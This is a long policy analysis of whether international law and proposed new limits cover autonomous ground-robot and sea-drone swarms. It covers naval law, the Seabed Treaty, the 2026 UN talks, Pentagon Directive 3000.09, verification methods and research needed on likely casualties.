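Explosive boats that head straight for a ship resemble torpedoes more than mines. The torpedo rule would require them to sink or disarm themselves after a failed attack, but a drone boat can turn round and try again, so it is unclear when it has "missed". The San Remo Manual's test is whether the torpedo has "completed its run", which suits a drone better. Stray boats are a real danger. An early Ukrainian drone boat washed ashore near Sevastopol in September 2022.

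Lawyers also disagree about whether armed sea drones are legally weapons or vessels. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Some argue that operators ashore can be the crew. Others say that an uncrewed boat can't be a warship and so lacks a warship's rights to attack and to stop other ships. If the boat is only a weapon, like a torpedo, this objection doesn't apply, but it becomes harder to argue that the boat is exempt from the torpedo rule.

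The Hague Convention's rule on blockades is weak because it forbids laying contact mines off enemy coasts only when done "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", and a navy can almost always name another object. The convention also doesn't fully cover the war in the Black Sea, because Russia never joined it. However, the International Court of Justice has treated the duty to warn peaceful shipping of mines as a matter of basic humanity, in a 1949 case about British warships and a 1986 case about Nicaragua's ports. The same reasoning would support a duty to announce where a swarm of waiting sea drones is.

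### The Seabed Treaty

The 1971 Seabed Treaty is one of the few treaties under which the WMD label would matter directly. Its parties, including the United States, Russia and China, promise not to "emplant or emplace" on the seabed nuclear weapons "or any other types of weapons of mass destruction". But even if governments classed drone swarms as WMD, as Viveros Álvarez wants, the treaty would rule out very little.

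To begin with, the ban effectively starts 12 nautical miles, or about 22 kilometres, from the coast. Closer in, it applies neither to the coastal state nor to the seabed under that state's territorial waters, which nowadays usually extend the full 12 miles. Waiting drones would be most dangerous to crowded ships near harbour entrances, and those are in the zone the treaty leaves out. (A foreign navy that put weapons there in peacetime would violate the coastal state's sovereignty instead.)

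The word "emplace" is also a problem. When the United States joined the treaty, its officials said that a submarine resting on the bottom would not break it, because the submarine could move off through the water and so counted as a ship. They thought the treaty did cover nuclear-armed vehicles that can move only by crawling along the seabed. By this interpretation, an underwater drone that was a WMD could legally settle on the bottom for a month, but a tracked robot that was a WMD could not. This reading has stood for half a century, and the major naval powers have no reason to give it up, although one could object that a drone waiting for months to attack is much more like a mine than a resting submarine.

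The treaty would more easily cover fixed equipment, because it also bans structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". A charging station or launch pod on the deep seabed might fall under this ban if it served only a swarm that counted as WMD. DARPA once worked on pods that could lie on the ocean floor for years and then release drones to the surface, though it did not intend them to carry weapons.

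### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Many governments want new rules because the older treaties leave so many gaps. Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on a final report. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said it was adopted on Friday 4 September, according to the automatic transcript accompanying the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries agreed on the Saturday. The dates probably differ because delegates had officially stopped the clock.

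The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon could cover ground and sea swarms, because it depends on what a system "is capable of" rather than on where it operates. In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that a system is still autonomous if people choose only a category of targets and leave it to find the individual ones. But the description treats a "specific group of targets" differently, such as a formation that the attackers have identified themselves.

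Under this distinction, a swarm of boats that searches an area for any warship would count as an autonomous weapon. If a commander picked out five ships and the swarm only decided which boat would attack which ship, it might not count. The distinction seems sensible, since a person has chosen the targets in the second case, but it leaves open how large or loosely defined a "specific group" can be, and a commander might try to treat everyone in a besieged district as one.

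A draft from December 2025 also described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", according to the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2026). Under wording like this, inspectors could judge a swarm together with its command software and would not have to look for autonomy in each robot.

The final report is weaker than many governments wanted. In August, the ICRC (2026) had welcomed a draft ban on using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It said that this ban, together with requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, put the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text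 on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", references to traceability and explainability, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI.

The remaining text still requires human control and judgement, and the chair said that users must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But the consensus report creates no new law. Turkey said so when it agreed to join the consensus, adding that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect each state's existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and so doesn't accept that the report's paragraph on legal reviews gives it a new duty to conduct them.

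The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but its votes show how much support there is for one. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had just proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028.

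The CCW's Review Conference rejected that plan in November because the convention works by consensus, which lets a single state block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states cut back the text on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

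The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks serious governments will now have to go elsewhere, and the events of that night make this hard to dispute. Russia argues that existing law is enough, and the United States prefers voluntary rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

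The CCW itself offers a way round the veto. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, points out that Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a negotiating conference. That takes 65 of the 128, and the coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But states that are open to negotiations may not be willing to defy Russia and the United States to start them. Calling swarms WMD might even make this route harder, because Article 8 provides for protocols on "conventional weapons", and an opponent could argue that WMD should be negotiated elsewhere.

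### American policy under Directive 3000.09

The United States limits its own autonomous weapons mainly through Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, first before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt from the review.

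The directive applies on land, at sea and in the air, and it sets no limit on the number of weapons in a swarm. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so one decision to release 91 boats into an area might satisfy the directive if the commander understood what they would do there. The directive excludes mines. If a manufacturer persuaded the Pentagon that a robot that lies in wait was a mine, the robot would not need the senior review, but it would come under Amended Protocol II.

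This policy may soon change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS. The debate over the update is partly about definitions, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing ones over replacing them. Any new version will be easier to change than a treaty, because a directive binds only the American military and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other government.

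## What new limits have been proposed, and would they cover ground and sea swarms?

Governments have not agreed on what new international rules on autonomous weapons should forbid. Researchers and campaigners have suggested limits based on a weapon's size, target or owner, or on the power of the whole swarm. Most of these ideas came from fears about small aircraft, so a rule that would stop a swarm of flying drones might not apply to ground robots or sea drones.

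### A minimum size

In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. Russell, who was there, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the group considered setting a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload. Autonomous weapons below these limits would be illegal, but the major powers could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thinks this could be enough to eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

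The idea has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After an engineer in Russia designed a bullet that burst inside the person it hit, the country's diplomats feared an arms race and called an international meeting. The governments that attended renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Armies could keep large shells for destroying buildings, but not small ones that mainly made wounds worse. Russell says the ban still holds "at least approximately". The objection to bullets that explode inside people has lasted much better than the weight limit, since soldiers now routinely fire explosive grenades that weigh about 230 grams.

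On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell suggested that the threshold for autonomous weapons might be "a five kilogram or 20 kilogram payload". The table applies both thresholds to several kinds of weapon, assuming each chose its own targets. The figures for the two aircraft are Russell's, and those for the guns are typical weights.

| Weapon | Approximate load | Ban below 5 kg | Ban below 20 kg |
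|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone | 1.4 kg of explosive | Banned | Banned |
| Robot dog with a rifle | 4 kg | Banned, if guns count | Banned, if guns count |
| Tracked robot with a machine gun | 10–20 kg with ammunition | Allowed | Banned, if guns count |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | 23 kg of explosive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explosive sea drone | Hundreds of kilograms | Allowed | Allowed |

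Sea drones would be exempt under either threshold. For ground robots, much depends on how the drafters treat guns. A robot armed with only a machine gun carries no explosive payload, so a rule requiring every autonomous weapon to carry at least 5 kilograms of explosive would ban it, whatever its size. A rule exempting weapons above a certain total weight would allow it, since even the small Odyssey weighs 800 kilograms. Small legged robots, the most worrying ground robots in terms of cost, could also be exempt if the threshold were low. Unitree's Go2 can carry 7 or 8 kilograms, so an army could load it with more than 5 kilograms of explosive.

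A size limit forces an attacker to buy bigger vehicles, which usually means fewer of them. Russia's Shahed drones carry about 50 kilograms of explosive, and estimates of their price commonly range from $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, $25 million would buy 714, the same as the number of Odysseys. Each Shahed can do far more damage than a $500 drone, so deaths would fall by less than the number of drones, but the weapons would be harder to hide and launch. High prices already hold back ground robots and sea drones, and the limit would extend those prices to aircraft. That is a fair reason not to limit larger vehicles, but it would weaken if they became cheap.

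Russell considers the compromise better than nothing but far from ideal. Adopting it would mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably appear.

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, and Dieter Suter have proposed limits on small armed aircraft. An inspector can measure an aircraft and see whether it carries a weapon, which is much easier than examining its software. But these limits would not cover ground robots or boats, and would affect a sea drone only if it carried small aircraft.

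*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, a roadmap published in IEEE Spectrum in October 2019, relied much less on size (Arkin, Kaelbling, Russell and colleagues, 2019). The seven people who wrote it disagreed about a ban, and they included Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*. The roadmap proposed a renewable five-year moratorium on autonomous weapons that select and attack people on foot. Weapons that attack vehicles or equipment would stay legal, whether they flew, drove or floated.

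The roadmap included a possible exception for weapons above a certain explosive weight, which could be allowed to target hand-held arms, such as rifles, as long as they adequately protected non-combatants. On land this could be a large loophole, because an explosive robot that attacks a rifle will usually kill whoever is holding it.

### A ban on attacking people

Campaigners want to make the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons permanent. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that the UN talks had not addressed these weapons. The coalition's *Regulating autonomy leaflet* (2021) sets out a wider plan covering every system that uses sensors to determine when and where force will occur. The plan would prohibit some of these systems and set rules for the rest. It would include both ground robots and sea drones, since the test doesn't depend on how a weapon moves.

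In *Beyond Deadlock*, the Polish philosopher Zając (2022) argues for a moratorium that states would renew every few years, because nobody knows whether software will eventually be able to follow the law of war. Zając opposes a complete ban and would let autonomous weapons attack targets that a commander had marked, or things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The software would then not have to recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers. A tank usually remains a lawful target whatever happens to its crew, and a warship can surrender in a way that a machine can recognise.

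This proposal best fits the dangers of ground robots. It would cover a robot dog with a rifle and an 800-kilogram robot with a machine gun, without any argument about payloads. It would also cover a robot that waits by a road and shoots people, which the Ottawa Convention on landmines probably doesn't cover. Most of the robots in the reported attack near Lyman would remain legal, because people controlled them and they carried anti-tank weapons.

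Most sea drones would also stay legal. They attack ships, so a rule based on targets would treat them as anti-ship weapons even if everyone aboard died. That exemption seems reasonable because most ships carry few people. The rule would not cover an attack on a crowded ferry, but the law already forbids attacking a civilian ferry with any weapon.

The wording of the exemption matters more on land. If a treaty allowed all "anti-vehicle" weapons, an army could stockpile robots that attack any car they find, killing the people inside without targeting them. Zając's wording would not allow this, since a family car isn't military by nature.

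Some weapons could also change category with a software update. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). A gun that shoots only at drones isn't anti-personnel, but the same kind of gun on a ground robot might become so if an update let it target people.

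### Limits on the whole swarm

If governments classed armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) as WMD, the label would cover ground and sea swarms as well as aerial ones, because Kallenborn's definition of a drone includes vehicles on land and water. The label alone would not forbid anything. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn suggested using it to extend Resolution 1540, in which the UN Security Council requires states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. An extended resolution would bind every UN member without a new treaty, but any of the five permanent members could veto it, and it would not limit governments' own swarms.

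Kallenborn has also proposed a swarm score, which would measure a swarm's destructive power from the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. A treaty could set a maximum score. The score is attractive because it would apply to the whole swarm rather than to each vehicle, but a score based on munitions could be badly misleading for ground and sea swarms.

A score that multiplied the number of vehicles by the explosive each one carries would overrate sea drones relative to aircraft and miss ground robots armed with machine guns. The 50,000 aircraft that $25 million buys would score 70 tonnes if each carried as much explosive as a Kargu-2. At 300 kilograms each, 91 sea drones would score about 27 tonnes, or 39% as much, yet even the highest estimate of deaths from those boats was less than a tenth of the toll from the aircraft. A force of 714 ground robots with machine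 guns would score zero because the score counts only explosives.

The drafters could assign guns a value and give explosives at sea a lower one. The score would then measure how many people a weapon can reach, which depends on where an army sends it. A government could also keep ten swarms, each below the limit, and link them by software when war began. If the cap applied only to true swarms, a large group of drones that was not a true swarm would escape it, even with the same munitions. Someone would have to test whether the score predicts harm before any of this could become law.

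One of Zając's lesser-known suggestions may suit swarms better. To limit how much firepower a machine controls, Zając proposes a moratorium on automating the work of officers above the lowest tactical level, such as those who direct a company of perhaps one or two hundred soldiers. Applied to swarms, the rule would stop software from planning and running an attack by a hundred ground robots, even if each robot was simple. It would also apply to boats, and it would cover software that assigns targets to vehicles that merely follow orders. It would be difficult to define when software that divides tasks among vehicles counts as doing an officer's work.

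### Controls on who gets them

Robert Trager, a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks governments should first try to stop advanced autonomous weapons from spreading. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that major powers rarely give up a militarily important technology unless they have a substitute. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons, so the others were not in much greater danger when the Soviet Union cheated. Autonomous weapons may eventually do things that nothing else can, so Trager expects no major power to renounce them.

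Russell draws the opposite lesson from the same history. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons could become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after concluding that they would make the United States less secure. Russell thinks cheap swarms threaten powerful countries in the same way. This argument works better for small aircraft than for large vehicles, because a robotic warship would not give a poor country or a terrorist group the same cheap way to threaten the United States.

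Trager's approach would let the major powers keep their weapons and ask other countries to go without them. He accepts that some of those countries would need security guarantees in return and that the plan might fail. But he thinks it could support a norm against using the weapons, because rivals would probably use them if they all had effective versions.

Existing export controls cover ground and sea robots unevenly:

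- The Missile Technology Control Regime is strictest about rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It doesn't cover ground robots or boats.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, lists military ground vehicles and vessels. Each member decides for itself what to license, and neither China nor Iran belongs.

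The spread of large vehicles should be easier to control. Kallenborn expects a swarm that includes large ground vehicles with artillery to spread less readily than one made of quadcopters. Zając argues that larger weapons are also harder to smuggle, and proposes a moratorium on making autonomous weapons below a certain size. But sea drones can be much smaller than warships, and the Houthis already use explosive boats.

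In the podcast, Russell suggests controlling armed robots through their manufacturers, much as governments control chemical weapons. The basic chemistry of those weapons is simple, but governments track the ingredients through the companies that sell them. Suppliers of suitable vehicles could likewise have to check their customers and account for large orders. Russell doubts that this would stop somebody from building 20 or 30 weapons, but thinks it could prevent an attack with 100,000. That would leave a gap on land and at sea, because controls that reliably caught orders for 100,000 robots would miss an order for 714 robots or 91 boats.

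An entry in the UN Register of Conventional Arms would be a much milder measure. Governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports to the register, which already has a category for armed unmanned aircraft. It covers armoured vehicles with weapons of at least 12.5 millimetres calibre, so a lightly armoured robot might qualify if it carried a heavy machine gun, but not an ordinary one. At sea, it covers vessels of 500 tonnes or more, and smaller ones only if they can launch missiles or torpedoes at least 25 kilometres. Most explosive drone boats are well below these thresholds. A new category could include them, but reporting a purchase doesn't prevent it, and weapons a country builds for itself wouldn't be reported as imports.

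Regional bans would bind fewer countries but might be easier to agree on. Zając counts 13 Latin American states, a majority of the region, that had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons by 2022, and points to Africa's treaty against nuclear weapons as a model. Such a ban could benefit neighbours who fear each other's ground robots, but it would offer much less protection from sea drones, because a country outside the region could launch them from international waters.

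### The case against new limits

The simplest argument against new limits is that the law already forbids the worst uses. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, explains it in Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). Murdering civilians is illegal with any weapon, so a treaty that repeated the ban would add nothing. On this view, the law should regulate the results of an attack rather than the process behind it, and armies should use machines if they someday make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

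Scharre also gives the best reply, which comes from the history of landmines. The law allowed armies to lay mines if they marked and recorded the minefields. Many scattered mines from the air instead, and civilians went on dying after the wars ended. Campaigners concluded that mines were too dangerous to leave with armies that would not follow the rules. The comparison is closest for ground robots that lie in wait for people. It is weaker for sea drones that attack warships, because fewer civilians are likely to be nearby.

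Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect military and humanitarian benefits. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued that well-designed systems could react faster than people, distinguish targets better, reduce accidental attacks and let investigators audit what operators and commanders did. Faster reactions would help slow vehicles much less than fast ones. A boat travelling at 70 kilometres an hour takes over half an hour to cover 40 kilometres, so somebody has time to approve a target unless the enemy jams the link. Auditing doesn't require a machine to choose the target, since a remotely controlled robot can keep records too.

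In an essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, suggests regulating the safety of autonomous weapons without banning any type. She would require manufacturers and armed forces to certify to an international standard that a weapon is safe and has strong protection against hacking. She would also end American arms makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Certification could work equally well on land and at sea. But it would not stop a government that wanted to kill civilians, because a weapon can be completely reliable at killing them.

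A ban is hardest to justify for a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Ukraine has relied on ground robots and sea drones for this reason, but people controlled nearly all of them, so a ban on full autonomy would not have prevented their use. Remote control, however, requires operators, whom an outnumbered army can't easily spare, and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A limit on sea swarms would particularly hurt such a country, and the evidence so far suggests that it would save relatively few lives from direct attack.

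Even Russell told Communications of the ACM that working on AI weapons while arguing for a ban could be "morally consistent", for example when defending one's country against a larger enemy that had attacked it with AI weapons. That is a reason to insist that a ban bind both sides, but it doesn't show that such a ban would leave both worse off. As a fallback, Zając suggests a no-first-use policy, which would let a country keep autonomous weapons to respond to an enemy that used them first. This would protect an outnumbered country better than disarming unilaterally, but both sides would build the weapons and might accuse each other of using them first.

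Opponents of limits can also underestimate the risk of escalation when both sides have fast autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, warns that two such forces facing each other in a crisis could escalate before anyone intervened. Russell argues that weapons spread beyond the armies that first buy them, citing the 75 million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands. Cheap robot dogs could spread in a similar way, though large uncrewed submarines are unlikely to.

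### Checking software and counting vehicles

A government will be reluctant to give up a useful weapon if its rivals can cheat. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a switch in software. Armies would not let foreign inspectors read that software. Even if they did, Altmann notes, the armies could upload a different version after the inspectors left.

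A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check. Inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and weapon mounts on land and sea vehicles as well as aircraft. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 and won't give them up soon. Ukraine's use of ground robots and sea drones has since made a ban even less likely.

Counting large vehicles is feasible. Under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, governments exchanged information about their tanks, including photographs, weight and the calibre of the main gun. Altmann would add the size of remotely controlled weapons to a similar exchange. Robotic tanks would fit easily into this system, and so would ships like Sea Hunter, a 132-foot crewless vessel that Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* describes. Smaller vehicles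 are harder to count, whether they move on land, at sea or in the air. An explosive boat can fit inside a lorry, and a robot dog can't be identified as a weapon until somebody attaches a gun.

A count of vehicles also doesn't show which ones can choose targets. Russell suggests counting control stations as well, because an army with a hundred million weapons and five stations obviously doesn't plan to have people control them. He also suggests keeping the firing circuit physically separate from the onboard computer, so that only a remote signal could fire the weapon. But an army could have software at the base send that signal. Counting stations is also less informative on land and at sea, where the numbers are smaller. A navy could easily build 91 stations for 91 boats and leave them empty.

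Gubrud and Altmann would therefore check attacks after they happen. Their method uses a hash, a short code that software computes from a recording. Changing any part of the recording changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code. It would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the order to attack.
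2. A sealed device at the station stores a hash of the recording and the time of the order.
3. The station sends the code to a second sealed device on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the recordings are no longer militarily sensitive, they ask for some of them and check that each one still produces the same code.

If the order came before the shot and the codes match, the inspectors have good evidence that a person ordered the attack. They still don't know whether that person looked carefully or approved whatever the software suggested. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, but the system still needs development and testing. Explosive boats and ground robots that blow themselves up destroy the device they carry, so Altmann would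 have them send their data to the control station just before the attack.

The method is hardest to use underwater. A typical hash is 256 bits long, so even an acoustic modem that sends 2,000 bits a second could transmit one in about an eighth of a second. But the modem couldn't send the operator live video of the target. A treaty that required a person to see and approve each target would therefore rule out most attacks by submerged drones, unless they trailed a communication cable, as many torpedoes do. Navies that value underwater drones for their ability to work without contact would probably resist such a treaty.

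Captured drones can provide further evidence of whether a human was in control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends that investigators examine their flight logs, video and hardware. A drone with no means of receiving instructions probably operated by itself, but one with an AI chip may still have had a human operator. Military drones may also encrypt or destroy their data. Investigators will probably find this work easier on land, where a disabled robot stays on the ground and can be captured, than at sea, where a boat blows itself up if it reaches its target and may sink if it doesn't.

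Kallenborn would also look at how many drones took part and how quickly they reacted. If thousands of aircraft adapt together to the enemy's actions, a person is unlikely to be steering each one. That inference is much weaker for ten boats or 28 ground robots, because an army could easily find an operator for each one.

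## What research would show whether they need limits?

Part of the dispute over limits is moral. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will want a ban whatever the casualty figures. But much of the dispute is about facts that nobody has measured, such as how many people a ground swarm would kill for a given budget, how many vehicles one person can control, and how well a harbour can defend itself. Researchers could study all of these, but they should announce in advance which results would favour limits, because otherwise both sides could claim almost any result as support.

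### The unknown that matters most

The number of people an attack kills depends on the price of each vehicle, the share of vehicles that reach people, and how many people each of those vehicles kills. To compare these unknowns, suppose again that an attacker has $25 million. Aircraft cost $3,300 each, ground robots $35,000 and sea drones $273,000, and a quarter of each type reach people. An aircraft that reaches people kills one person, and a ground robot or sea drone kills five. The five is a guess, since nobody has published a reliable figure. Each row after the first changes only one unknown.

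| What varies | Deaths from aircraft | Deaths from ground robots | Deaths from sea drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,900 | 890 | 110 |
| Price | 1,250–12,500 ($5,000 down to $500) | 90–3,100 ($350,000 down to $10,000) | 100–310 ($300,000 down to $100,000) |
| Arrival rate, 10% to 90% | 760–6,800 | 360–3,200 | 45–410 |
| Deaths per arrival | 380–1,900 (0.2 to 1) | 90–3,600 (0.5 to 20) | 0–2,300 (0 to 100) |

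Varying deaths per arrival can produce all six possible rankings. Varying the price or the arrival rate can produce only three, in which aircraft come first or second and sea drones come second or last.

Doubling the deaths per arrival has the same effect in the formula as halving the price, but people know much less about deaths per arrival. An arrival rate of 25% can rise fourfold at most, whereas deaths per boat could be zero, or as high as 100 if 23 boats together sank one very crowded ferry. These ranges are partly guesswork, and the unknowns affect one another, since a cheap robot is usually small and carries less. Still, deaths per arrival is the first thing to study, and the hardest, because nobody can ethically run the experiment.

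### Existing models of swarm attacks

The Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in California, has produced several models of swarm attacks. One student project, *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), simulated eight explosive aerial drones attacking an American destroyer. The students ran the attack 500 times in a spreadsheet, and chance partly determined which drones the crew detected and shot down. On average, 3.82 of the eight hit the ship.

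That result depends on a difficult scenario for the crew:

- The destroyer was alone and close to shore, on its way into port.
- The crew could not use its missiles or main gun, partly because civilians were nearby.
- Four of the drones had human pilots, and the other four were Harpies, which hunt for radar signals.
- All eight were equally hard to shoot down and did equal damage.

People coordinated the launches, so these were a mass of drones rather than a swarm. In his paper for the Observer Research Foundation, Kallenborn cites the project as showing that eight drones were "enough to overwhelm" a destroyer. That claim is too strong, because the students counted hits and did not estimate whether the ship would sink. Later experience also suggests that the weapons the project left out matter. American destroyers used missiles and main guns against Houthi drones in the Red Sea in 2023 and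 2024, and the Navy reported no hits on its ships.

The model is even less useful for estimating civilian deaths, because it includes no people, only a ship that drones either hit or miss. People in a city can run, hide or crowd together, which changes how many die. The attackers in the model were also all aircraft, so the average of four hits can't be used to estimate how many boats would get through.

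The school's work on much larger swarms began with boats. Hambling's *The U.S. Navy Plans To Foil Massive 'Super Swarm' Drone Attacks* reports that in 2016 Isaac Kaminer, an engineering professor there, was working on how to protect an aircraft carrier from small uncrewed boats. His team soon realised that aircraft and underwater drones might join such an attack, and called the combination a "super swarm". By 2021, according to Kallenborn, the school was exploring swarms of a million drones in the air, on the water and below it.

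A million drones is a planning figure, far more than the school has flown. The U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) reports that the school's record in August 2015 was 50 aircraft, in two groups of 25. Hambling thought million-drone swarms might be many years away, though Kaminer considered large hostile swarms an "imminent threat". The research is about protecting ships, and a defence that saves a carrier in simulation doesn't show how many people the same swarm would kill in a port.

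Newer models have the same limitation:

- Ang (2025), also from the school, simulates attacks by sea and aerial drones on merchant and naval supply ships, and asks whether the ships survive.
- The U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes software that simulates different combinations of aerial, surface and underwater vehicles. Its purpose is to help commanders choose vehicles for a mission.
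- Randow, Allaire and Mastroberardino (2026), in *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester’s laws*, extend a century-old set of equations in which, in the simplest version, each side's losses are proportional to the size of the other. Their version also tracks where the attacking drones are as they cross the battlefield towards fixed defences and interceptor drones.

The last approach could help estimate arrival rates for ground robots and boats as well as aircraft. But no public model from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover a ground swarm attacking civilians or compare land, sea and air swarms.

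### A fair comparison of casualties

A better study would simulate three attacks on the same coastal city, one with aircraft, one with ground robots and one with sea drones, with the same budget, population, time of day and warning for each. The modellers would need to know where people are at each hour, which mobile phone records can show, and how quickly they take shelter, which Ukraine and Israel could estimate from years of air-raid alarms. One version of the simulation should cover a day and another several months, because ground robots would be most dangerous in a siege.

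The modellers could rerun each attack without communication between the vehicles to see whether coordination adds many deaths. If it doesn't, a limit that covers only true swarms would miss most of the danger. They could also model an attack with the same $25 million spent on ordinary artillery. If shells killed more people than any of the robots, the death toll alone would be a poor reason to single out swarms.

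A government laboratory could run the study with secret data while a university team repeated it with public data. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but if ground robots or sea drones killed at least a third as many people as aircraft under most plausible assumptions, it would make sense to limit them along with aircraft. If they killed less than a tenth as many even under the assumptions most favorable to them, limits on them would need some other justification.

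### Records from current wars

The model's inputs should come from real missions where possible, but many published figures are of little use. Kallenborn, for example, cites an estimate that Ukraine lost 10,000 drones a month. Nobody can calculate an arrival rate from that, because an explosive drone that hits its target is lost too. Loss figures for explosive boats and ground robots have the same problem.

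Researchers would need a record of every armed mission, including the failures. It should show the type of vehicle, whether a person chose the target, whether the vehicle reached it, and who died. If missions were independent, about 290 would be enough to estimate an arrival rate of around 25% to within five percentage points. Robots on the same road on the same day face the same dangers, so more missions would be needed. Ukraine already logs its ground robots' supply missions, and its defence ministry could give outside statisticians similar records of armed missions after a delay of several months.

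If ground robots killed many soldiers, who are armed, spread out and dug in, that would be strong evidence that they could kill many civilians. A low rate of soldier deaths would be much weaker evidence that civilians are safe from them, because civilians are easier targets.

A study of sea drones would be quicker. Insurers and flag states, the countries where ships are registered, have information about most attacks on merchant ships, so they could sort the deaths in the Black Sea by the weapon that caused them. If sea drones caused only a handful of the 40 or so deaths in 2026, the case for limiting them to save lives at sea would weaken further. If they caused nearly all of them, the case would be somewhat stronger, though the total would still be small.

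### Prices and output

An average price can obscure how little the cheapest dangerous weapon costs. Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute puts a small explosive drone at $500 and the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters at $20.5 million to $27.5 million. Uncrewed vessels include both $273,000 explosive boats and much larger missile-armed ships. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* reports that the Pentagon asked for $1.1 billion in its 2026 budget to buy such ships, which are up to 200 feet long.

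An arms-research institute could publish, twice a year, the lowest price of a working armed vehicle in each domain and the number that factories are making. It could estimate both from budgets, contracts, customs records and examinations of captured machines. The price should include the weapon and the software for choosing targets, which the advertised price of a civilian robot dog leaves out.

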